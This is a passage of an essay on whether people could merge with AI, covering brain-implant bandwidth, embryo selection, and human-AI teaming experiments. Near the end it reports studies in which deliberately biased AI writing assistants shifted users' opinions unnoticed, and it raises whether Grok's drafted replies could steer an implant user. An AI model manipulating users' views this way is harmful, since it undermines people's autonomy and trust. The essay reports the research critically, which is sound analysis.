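The claim that implant users have overtaken healthy people depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured ordinary mouse use at about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. That study used a different pointing task and a different measure, so it doesn't disprove Neuralink's mouse figure, but it shows why scores from different tests shouldn't be compared. The claim also compares a record, which is someone's best result, with an average of 8 to 10 bits per second.

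The record has risen slowly. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Noland Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024, when only 15% of his electrodes were working. His result suggests that the number of working electrodes was not his main limitation. The October 2026 record is 19% higher. Musk has suggested that reaching a megabit per second might take five years. If the record kept rising by 19% every 27 months, it would take about 150 years, though two scores are far too few for a forecast.

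Neuralink's more useful recent progress has been in reducing calibration, which users have to repeat because neural signals drift. The company says that training software on its accumulated recordings cut calibration for some participants from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In one experiment, it moved a decoder from one participant to another, kept 99% of the decoder's internal numbers fixed, and still outperformed the second person's existing decoder. These changes could save a disabled user hours each month, although they don't make the cursor faster.

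### Words per minute, in trials and in bits

A cursor-control record is a poor measure of how much someone can communicate, because English is predictable. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister put the information content of English at about one bit per character. At five characters per word, results from several trials convert as follows.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
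|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, academic trial | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing, academic trial with two people | up to 22 | 1.8 |
| Attempted speech, one man with ALS | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| Typing with imagined fingers, Neuralink | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, one woman with ALS | 62 | 5.2, before allowing for errors |
| Expert typist with healthy hands | 120 | 10 |

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reported a typing speed of 22 words a minute. Neuralink's 40 words a minute is faster, but still only a third of an expert typist's speed. Neuralink's participants come much closer to healthy people's performance on a grid task than they do in writing.

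The two speech trials show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The woman's system reached 62 words per minute but got almost one word in four wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The man's system was half as fast, but by its final session it was 97.5% accurate, or one wrong word in forty, which is good enough for a conversation. His results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine, according to Fierce Biotech's *Using AI and brain implants, researchers reconnect ALS patient*. Software continues to improve, and Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, cut the error rate of one kind of decoder from 24.69% to 10.22%.

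Differences in vocabulary size complicate these comparisons, because a decoder limited to 50 words makes fewer mistakes but leaves its user unable to say most things. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) proposes a measure that judges a system against the words its user may want. A system that offered only "water", "nurse" and "yes" would score poorly for a user who wanted to discuss her will.

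Neuralink aims to restore speech at 140 words per minute, or about 12 bits per second by the same conversion. That would be an enormous gain for someone who has lost her voice, but healthy people already converse at that speed.

### The sheep that reached 200 bits per second

Paradromics, a company in Texas, claims a much higher rate of over 200 bits per second. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) call this the highest rate reported for a brain-computer interface. They estimate about 10 bits per second for electrode grids on the brain's surface and about 1 for devices inside blood vessels.

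The company measured this rate in sheep. Paradromics' *Think Fast* explains that researchers played tones to the sheep, recorded activity in the auditory cortex, and used software to predict the tones from the recordings. To demonstrate this with text, they assigned a sequence of five tones to each letter, so the sheep did not need to read, choose or intend anything.

This is a reasonable test of hardware, but the company misleadingly describes the result as 10 to 20 times higher than the rates in human trials. People selecting squares in those trials were transmitting decisions, while the sheep's brain was responding to sounds. Brains take in sound far faster than they make decisions. If the sheep figure holds up, it suggests that recording equipment can already carry much more information than a person chooses to send.

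Paradromics has since implanted its device in people. Surgeons at the University of Michigan gave a woman with motor neuron disease the first long-term implant in June 2026, after a temporary test in another patient in 2025. On 14 September, Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used it to answer open-ended questions in her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. Her use of the implant is better evidence of a working interface than the sheep experiment, even though she surely transmitted far fewer than 200 bits per second.

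### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that the person is the slow part. They estimate the information rate of human behaviour by counting only differences that matter to a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard she presses it. An advanced typist produces ten characters per second, which is about 10 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft also manage about 10 bits per second.

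Slow movement can't fully explain why people process so little information per second, because the rate is also low when they only have to take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65 / 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The senses collect around a billion bits per second.

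If this is right, a faster link would do little for a healthy person. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk, with a Neuralink implant, would communicate at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in the research, said in the Scientific American article *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

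The estimate is imprecise. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading English. The figure also depends on which differences count as meaningful. For example, a singer's tone of voice can matter more than her words. Even at 50 bits per second, a person would be 20,000 times slower than a link carrying one megabit per second.

A stronger objection is that every measurement so far used a natural body and a fixed task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans might exist and leaves its size to be determined by experiments. Jiang doubts that it could be faster by orders of magnitude, partly because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace. An implant might also detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or an insult that he decided to keep to himself.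 These signals are information about him that he has not consented to communicate. If the system waits for him to confirm what he means, its speed is limited by how quickly he can do so.

Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that an implant may have to record a great deal of neural activity to recover 10 bits per second of intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle sells high-capacity implants, but Jiang, who declares no competing interests, says much the same. Angle adds that people want to feel a robot arm as their own instead of giving it orders. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they aren't evidence that a healthy user would think faster. A faster link might save her some typing, but under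 the bottleneck formula it cannot speed up the judgement behind what she types.

### Getting information in

Sending information into the brain is a separate problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that screens and eyes already deliver text well, and measurements support this. People read English at 28 to 45 bits per second, but the world record holder in a five-minute memory contest memorized binary digits at about 5 bits per second. Like the Landauer experiments that Minsky cited, this suggests that people memorize information more slowly than they read it. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned day and night for a hundred years, at the pace of a champion card memorizer, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

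Surgeons have implanted electrode arrays in some blind people's eyes to stimulate the surviving nerve cells with signals from a camera. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of work on these implants, all the recipients remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Neuralink is developing a vision implant called Blindsight. The FDA granted it a designation in 2024 that speeds up review, but the company had not announced a date for a human trial by the end of October 2026. Work on touch has gone better. Jiang cites an experiment in which stimulating the brain to produce sensations of touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

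Skills would be harder to transmit than pictures. A pianist's ability depends on her hands, hearing and muscle control, so copying her brain activity into a man with shorter fingers would not let him play her repertoire. Jiang thinks stimulation might help the man learn faster, but it would not replace practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts into the brain, which would matter more than physical skills to a lawyer or a scientist.

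The implant trials above enrol patients, so they can't show whether an implant would make a healthy person cleverer. The nearest evidence comes from studies of memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes there for medical reasons, with patterns based on the patients' own successful memories. Their recall improved by about a third. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues applied weak currents through the scalps of healthy people aged 65 to 88 for twenty minutes on each of four days. The participants remembered word lists better, and the benefit lasted at least a month. This improved healthy people's memory without surgery, but remembering more words from a list is a very small step towards competing with a superintelligence.

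### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, says it hopes to avoid the limits of electrodes by connecting to neurons with molecules and sending signals by ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. OpenAI describes the approach as a combination of biology, devices and AI that would work at "much higher bandwidth". Merge Labs' scientific founders are Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI will work with them on AI models for science and expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals.

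The company behind this plan reportedly raised $252 million, and *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) lists its reported valuation as $850 million, compared with $9 billion for Neuralink. OpenAI's announcement gives no measured transfer rate. An interface that needed no brain surgery would be valuable even at 10 bits per second, because many more healthy people would be willing to use it. If Zheng and Meister are right, though, its higher bandwidth would mostly give the computer more information about the user without letting her say more.

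### Choosing and editing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

The expected gain over a random choice follows from a short formula:

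gain = *k* × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *R*² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings share parents and so differ less than strangers do. The factor *k* is how far above average the best of several random draws is likely to be, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

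| Embryos | Gain if the score predicts 50% of differences | Gain if it predicts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 IQ points | 1.3 IQ points |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.9 |

The gains in the middle column match those in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that scientists would learn to read nearly all of the relevant genetic variation. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the polygenic scores available at the time and estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Better scores would raise this gain, but choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would add only about 60%, and few women can produce a hundred.

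These are averages, and a child could easily turn out less able than the embryo her parents rejected would have. Some embryos also fail to implant, which leaves fewer to choose from. Shulman and Bostrom considered a more powerful method, in which laboratories would turn embryo cells into eggs and sperm and repeat the selection over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. This might produce people more able than anyone alive, but only if laboratories can make human eggs and sperm and the scores stay accurate far outside the range of existing people.

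Gene editing changes DNA instead of choosing among natural combinations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting a mutation in his liver cells. He will not pass the change on to his children. Both cases involved a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and scientists often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. If each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 correct edits and no harmful mistakes elsewhere in the DNA.

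### A child conceived in 2027

An adult can get an implant this year and use it within weeks, but a child conceived in 2027 won't turn twenty until about 2048 and would probably need several more years to become a capable researcher.

AI systems have changed much faster than that. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer times. These are mostly software tasks with clear goals, and half the attempts fail, so the numbers don't mean that AI can replace a person for two working days. Anthropic estimated in *When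 AI builds itself* (2026) that the length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold between the child's conception and her birth.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A genetically enhanced child conceived today would still be a baby then. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Among those who assumed it would happen before 2100, the median expert answered 2050, and the median forecaster with a strong record answered 2047. The child would be starting her career at about that time.

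The comparison would change if governments halted AI development for twenty years or more, under the kind of plan Yudkowsky and Soares favour. If a population's average IQ rose by 2.5 points and the spread stayed the same, it would have about 1.7 times as many people above 145. With a rise of 11.5 points, it would have more than nine times as many.

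## Experiments on people working jointly with AI systems

Nobody has built a hybrid that researchers could test, but many people have worked with AI systems in experiments. These experiments are the closest available test of what the human part of a hybrid would add and whether the human would still decide what to do.

### What a person adds to an AI system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

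The experiments used very different tasks, so the review put the results on a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for small samples, it is

*g* = (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the human-AI pairs would score 6.4 points above people alone (*g* = 0.64) and 2.3 points below the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23). The second gap is small, but someone who cared only about the score would usually have done better using only the person or only the AI, whichever scored higher.

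Pairs of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

The review covers one group of researchers who used the same set-up for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 90%.

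Each hotel review was either fake or genuine, so a participant who overruled the AI either corrected a mistake or made one. Over 100 reviews, the pairs got four fewer right than the AI alone, so participants must have overruled it wrongly four more times than rightly, and would have done better to agree with it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people know when to trust their own judgement on tasks they are good at, but not on tasks they are bad at. If so, someone who merged with a superintelligence would, like these participants, be bad at knowing when to overrule it, and this would be true of nearly every task.

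However, most of the AI systems in the review were older programs for classification or prediction, not chatbots. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. On open-ended tasks, such as writing, people working with AI did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but with only 34 results, the gain could have been due to chance.

### Trials with newer AI

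In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* with experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly non-generative | Generative only |
| Pairs compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Pairs compared with the better partner | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
| Experiments that also tested the AI alone | 106 | 54 |

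The loss looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. Still, the loss has persisted even though AI is now much more capable. The 2026 figure also rests on a small part of the research, because nearly nine in ten of the update's 451 experiments comparing pairs with people alone never checked whether the AI would have done better by itself.

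AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a job. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Experts can also fail to benefit from working with an AI system that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

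People may misjudge whether an AI is helping them. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, and allowed AI tools on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. The misjudgment matters more for merging, because someone with machine parts in their mind would have little besides their own impression to judge whether the parts were helping.

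### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people teaming up with machines that can beat them. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a chess program. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Once both men had a program to catch their tactical mistakes, Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

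In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Garry Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to analyze the right positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone. People still cite the tournament as evidence that humans and machines do best together.

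The programs kept improving, and there was less and less for the human to add. The best ones now have ratings of around 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the opponent's lead in rating points. With a lead of about 700, Carlsen would expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. This is only a rough figure, because programs and people get their ratings in separate competitions. But a player that far behind who overrules the program's move is nearly always making a mistake, much like the people judging hotel reviews.

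In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move and may use chess programs. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A player who knows which lines to analyse may still help the program a little, but almost never enough to win.

Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. People will probably remain useful for longer in law or politics. But the amateurs' victory in 2005 is no guide to chess today, and an experiment showing that people improve the results of current AI could become outdated in the same way.

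### A copilot that guesses what the user wants

Unlike a chess program, software connected to a brain often has to infer what its user is trying to achieve, because the signals are too poor to specify every movement.

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested AI "copilots" that infer a user's goal and help the user reach it. Three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down wore caps that pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The man tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and software turned these four states into movement left, right, up and down.

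An earlier version of the paper, Lee, Lee and colleagues' *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024), describes how the copilots work. One learned through reinforcement learning to push a cursor towards one of a few known targets. The other used a camera to find blocks and marked crosses on a table. The user steered a robot arm, which automatically picked up a block when it came within an inch of one and put it down when it came near a cross.

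The paralysed man's rate of hitting targets was 3.9 times higher with the cursor copilot, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. For the robot arm, the team counted how often each person moved one block to the right place.

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
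| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that, in a longer task, the man moved four blocks to four places in about six and a half minutes. He couldn't do it without the copilot. A review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives his success rate in this task as 93%, compared with his 10 out of 32 in the short task. The difference is probably partly because he could pick up a misplaced block and try again in the longer task, whereas a trial in the short task ended as soon as he put a block down anywhere.

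He chose which block to move and where to move it, while the copilot did the grasping. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, said that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. That is mostly right for these tasks, but in some early trials the copilot also used the direction of movement to infer which block or cross he was aiming for. It once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached.

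The copilot could also help only with goals its designers had listed. If a user had wanted to push a block aside, the arm would have picked it up instead. Lee and colleagues imagine a future copilot that sees a cup, receives the command "move forward", infers that the user is thirsty and brings the cup to his mouth. That guess would usually be right, but he might have wanted to pass the cup to a visitor. As with speech decoders, a copilot that is good at guessing common wishes makes it harder for the user to express uncommon ones.

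Fernández points out that the experiment had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not imitate daily life. The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but stopped because neither produced a clear signal when attempting leg movements.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automatic systems can outperform direct control by brain signals, but that users preferred more control. A patient at home can choose a slower setting that gives them more control, but an employee competing with faster colleagues might not be able to.

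### Starting an AI agent by thought

In October 2026 Neuralink tested a prototype that leaves far more to the AI. Its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak unaided, and connected his implant to Grok, an AI agent made by Musk's company xAI. iXBT's *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* describes how he says "Hey Neuralink" in his mind and then states a task, which Grok carries out by taking over the computer's operating system. He used to need a button to start and stop decoding his speech, but the software now detects when he is trying to speak.

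The man in the UCLA study steered the arm all the way to a block and could change his mind as he went, whereas Neuralink's participant gives an instruction and the agent chooses every click. If he told it to order dinner, it might pick the restaurant, the dish and the tip. He would get much more done with each word than with each cursor movement, but he would make a smaller share of the decisions.

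Neuralink has tested the new functions with only this participant, and Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) says that the company has not published detailed figures on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliable the link to Grok is. The company did report that one user of its speech interface reached 75 words per minute in his first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. At that error rate, if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong word in a twenty-word instruction is

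1 − 0.942²⁰ ≈ 70%.

A wrong word is usually harmless in a message to a friend, but in an instruction to an agent that controls the whole computer, it could lead the agent to delete the wrong folder. The user can prevent this by checking each instruction before the agent acts, but checking takes time.

Erler and Müller raise the possibility that a harmful command might come from an "automatic" thought that the user barely controls. They doubt that he would be fully responsible for it. A wake phrase makes such commands less likely, because the user has to think of the phrase before any command takes effect.

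The experiments also suggest that a company could nudge its users, and Musk controls both Neuralink and the maker of Grok. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* asked whether Musk could be influencing the answers of Smith, an earlier Neuralink user who cannot speak and had Grok draft his replies. Smith could reject any draft he disagreed with, but that protects him only if the drafts don't change what he thinks.

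### Writing help that changes the writer's opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether AI suggestions change people's opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about disputed public issues, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The opinions of those who received the suggestions moved towards that side. The suggestions influenced people more than reading similar arguments did, and warning participants about the bias did not reduce the effect. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased.

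In an earlier experiment from the same group, published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one answer. These people were about twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they held that opinion.

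The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose and measured opinions soon after the writing, so the changes may have faded within days. Many people also have no firm view about social media. But the writing assistants changed people's goals, whereas the AI in the chess matches and robot-arm tasks could only help or hinder someone in reaching a goal fixed in advance. If the machine part of a hybrid had the same effect on a person every day for ten years, her values could drift a long way, and she would feel in charge throughout because she would be getting what she wanted.

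### Whether a closer link would change the results

Supporters of merging can reply that all these people used separate tools. Perhaps pairs do badly because a person looking at a screen can't tell when the AI is right, and a direct link could convey doubts too quick or vague to type. Most of the experiments lasted only hours or weeks, and none involved a superintelligence. After years with one AI, a person might learn its weaknesses, as the amateurs in the 2005 chess tournament learned to use their programs.

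Giving people more information about the AI's answers has had mixed results. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a reliable difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the AI's answers came with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped human-AI pairs outperform the better partner alone. It is not obvious that the same explanations would work better through an implant.

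The computer scientist Marc Cavazza has tried something closer to a merger, in which brain signals adjust the AI's calculations while it runs. *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Human Augmentation*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, explains that his interface measures changes in the balance of activity between the two sides of the front of the brain and converts them into weights for a search program. Such a program looks for a solution by scoring possible next steps, and a weight can control how much it relies on its estimates of which steps are promising.

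*BCI Control of Heuristic Search Algorithms* reports a first test on two standard search problems, which showed that a person's mental state could influence the search. However, most participants were unfamiliar with the kind of problem involved. They also found it hard to produce the right mental state, partly because nothing in the task was emotionally attractive. Even when the method works, the person influences how the program searches but does not choose its goal.

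A closer link might do more for control than for performance. Paradromics says investors ask why anyone needs brain surgery if ChatGPT can write a novel from a few words. Part of its answer is that implants could give users more control. Someone who types six words and receives four hundred pages has made hardly any of the choices in the book. With a better link, she could object to a character or a sentence as the AI was writing it, and the book would be more her own. But the bottleneck described earlier would make the book take much longer to write, and it might well be worse.

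Researchers could test the reply directly by giving the same tasks to an AI alone, to people using that AI on a screen, and to people connected to it by an implant. If only the implant users did better than the AI alone, the closer link would have added something. None of the experiments above made that comparison, but Neuralink could run a small version now that it has connected an implant to Grok.

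## What implant users report and what the public accepts

At least 200,000 people live with some kind of neural implant, and a few have told researchers whether it came to feel like part of them. Surveys have asked the wider public about merging with machines, though most respondents have to imagine the technology.

### Two women with the same implant

In November 2010 a surgeon in Melbourne laid a strip of sixteen electrodes on the surface of Rita Leggett's brain. She was forty-nine and had had epilepsy all her life. The Seattle company NeuroVista had designed the device to predict seizures, and fifteen people received it in the first human trial. Once it had recorded about six of Leggett's seizures, researchers could tune the software to the brain activity that came before them. A red light on a handheld unit then warned her about fifteen minutes before a seizure. She took her medication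 in time, and the seizures stopped.

Christine Kenneally tells Leggett's story in a 2021 New Yorker article, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* Leggett said that she and the device had been "calibrated together" and had become one. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with Leggett and five other trial patients about their sense of self. Four said the implant had given them more confidence or control. One ignored it and carried on as before. Another said it had made her feel she had no control at all.

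Hannah Galvin hated her implant. As a child she had been devoted to dance, and she kept auditioning after her seizures began at sixteen. She coped by treating each seizure as a brief absence from a normal life, but the implant's warning light made this impossible. It flashed constantly because the device was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and she became depressed. One of the anonymous patients in the interviews tells almost the same story, so the two accounts should probably count as one case.

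The implant worked in both women. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the second kind of patient suffers because the device conflicts with how she sees herself. Leggett had always seen her epilepsy as an enemy, so she welcomed a warning that a seizure was coming.

The device only read signals and sent no current into the brain. One woman felt that she had merged with it and the other felt that it had invaded her, although it did none of their thinking. So a feeling of fusion is poor evidence that a machine has become part of someone's mind. Conversely, a person whose machine parts did most of her reasoning might notice nothing unusual.

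Other users describe something similar with robotic limbs. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on informed consent, cites Kögel and colleagues' interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. A woman named Nicole said that around the second day of training the robotic arm "became my arm", and she began to say that she, rather than the arm, had moved. Users also tended to blame themselves for the interface's errors. One got cross with himself after a wrong command because he thought he had not concentrated properly.

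That habit could be a problem with the AI copilots described earlier. If a copilot picks up the wrong block and the user assumes the mistake was his, he will try to concentrate harder when he should ask for better software. He may also take credit for choices the copilot made.

None of this shows how common such feelings are. Only one of the six patients said the implant had become her. Even in a random sample of all possible users, one in six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. These six were not a random sample, because they had volunteered for experimental brain surgery and then for an interview. Gilbert and colleagues recommend that future trials consider turning away patients who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. That might protect people like Galvin, but it would make later trials a worse guide to how the general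 public would react to an implant.

### Whether the implant made Leggett a new person

Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who led the interviews, believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and the device began to work together. Taken literally, this would mean that the new person ceased to exist when surgeons removed the device in 2013. But Leggett remembers her life before, during and after the implant, and her body survived throughout, so she is the same person under both psychological and biological theories of identity. She changed in how she saw herself and what she dared to do. Gilbert might not object to that description, since he strongly questions whether the self exists.

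Judy Illes, who co-wrote the interview study, does not believe that such interventions change who a person is, according to The Day, a news site for schools. The site suggests that control over Leggett's illness, rather than the chip, changed her life. A pill that prevented every seizure might have done as much for her confidence.

Parts of Leggett's story support this. While she still had the implant, she tried online dating for the first time and married a man she met that way. She left the handheld unit behind on her wedding day because it did not go with her dress and she felt she would be all right, which suggests that she did not regard the device as part of her mind. But she later learned to recognise the odd sensations that come before a seizure, and she is now free of seizures without the device. When Kenneally visited in 2020, she still wept at the mention of it. If she had valued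 it only for preventing seizures, she would have had less reason to miss it by then.

### What happened when the company failed

NeuroVista ran out of investors after spending $70 million. Leaving the implants in place would have been dangerous because the company would no longer be there to help if a battery died, a lead broke or the wound became infected. Leggett's husband asked her neurologist whether he could do anything to let her keep hers. jmason.ie's *A brain implant changed her life* (2024) quotes a report that the couple even asked about remortgaging their house.

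Accounts differ on how Leggett was treated. The headline of Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* says she "was forced" to have the device removed. In Kenneally's article, she is grateful that everyone was sympathetic and let her keep it for as long as possible. Both accounts can be true, because her doctors, however kind, could not maintain a device whose maker had closed.

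In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) followed one patient, Leggett, over six years. She reported that the implant had made her more able to act and that its removal had caused lasting trauma. They argue that removing it may have infringed her rights by taking away abilities she had gained. However, Gilbert first contacted Leggett two years after the operation, so she was describing life with the device from memory and after a painful loss. She also told Kenneally that she had gained something valuable from the experience and would love to have another implant.

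A right to keep an implant would be worth little if no one would replace the battery. Regulators could require a company to set aside money for maintenance before it operates on anyone, but this would make trials more expensive, so some would never start.

Leggett kept all her memories and her ability to reason when she lost the device. The accountant described earlier, who rents the machine parts of her mind, would lose some of hers if the supplier went bankrupt. Choosing an honest supplier would not protect her from that.

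### Personality change under deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's disease and tremor. It helps the great majority of patients, but some patients or their families report a change of character. Kenneally describes a woman who felt fifteen years younger and ruptured a disc trying to lift a pool table. Another woman walked ten kilometres to a psychologist's appointment nine days after surgery, and her family said they grieved for the person she had been.

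In 2006 a French team reported that, two years after successful operations, 65% of patients had seen a marriage or relationship break down and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect had not changed, and their anxiety was the same or better. One patient felt like an electronic doll, and another felt like RoboCop under remote control.

Those percentages are alarming, but they do not show that electrical stimulation changed anyone's character. Gilbert suspects that these couples had built their relationships around an illness. When a wife has nursed her husband for ten years and he suddenly recovers, both have to work out what the marriage is for. An equally effective drug might have caused the same trouble.

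Gilbert and four colleagues interviewed seventeen patients for *I Miss Being Me* (2017) and found that those who had felt most alienated by their illness felt most estranged from themselves after surgery. Their idea of self-estrangement includes both patients who felt they had lost control and patients who felt capable of almost anything.

Researchers disagree about how common these effects are. In 2018 Gilbert himself and two co-authors reviewed the literature and concluded that ethicists had written a great deal about personality change under stimulation based on very few first-hand studies. Philosophers are drawn to dramatic cases, which makes the problem look more common than it is. But poor results can also go unreported. Gilbert told Kenneally that companies have no obligation to publish failed trials, that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly, and that he knows of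 several who killed themselves after receiving an implant. Because these biases work in opposite directions, nobody can give a reliable rate.

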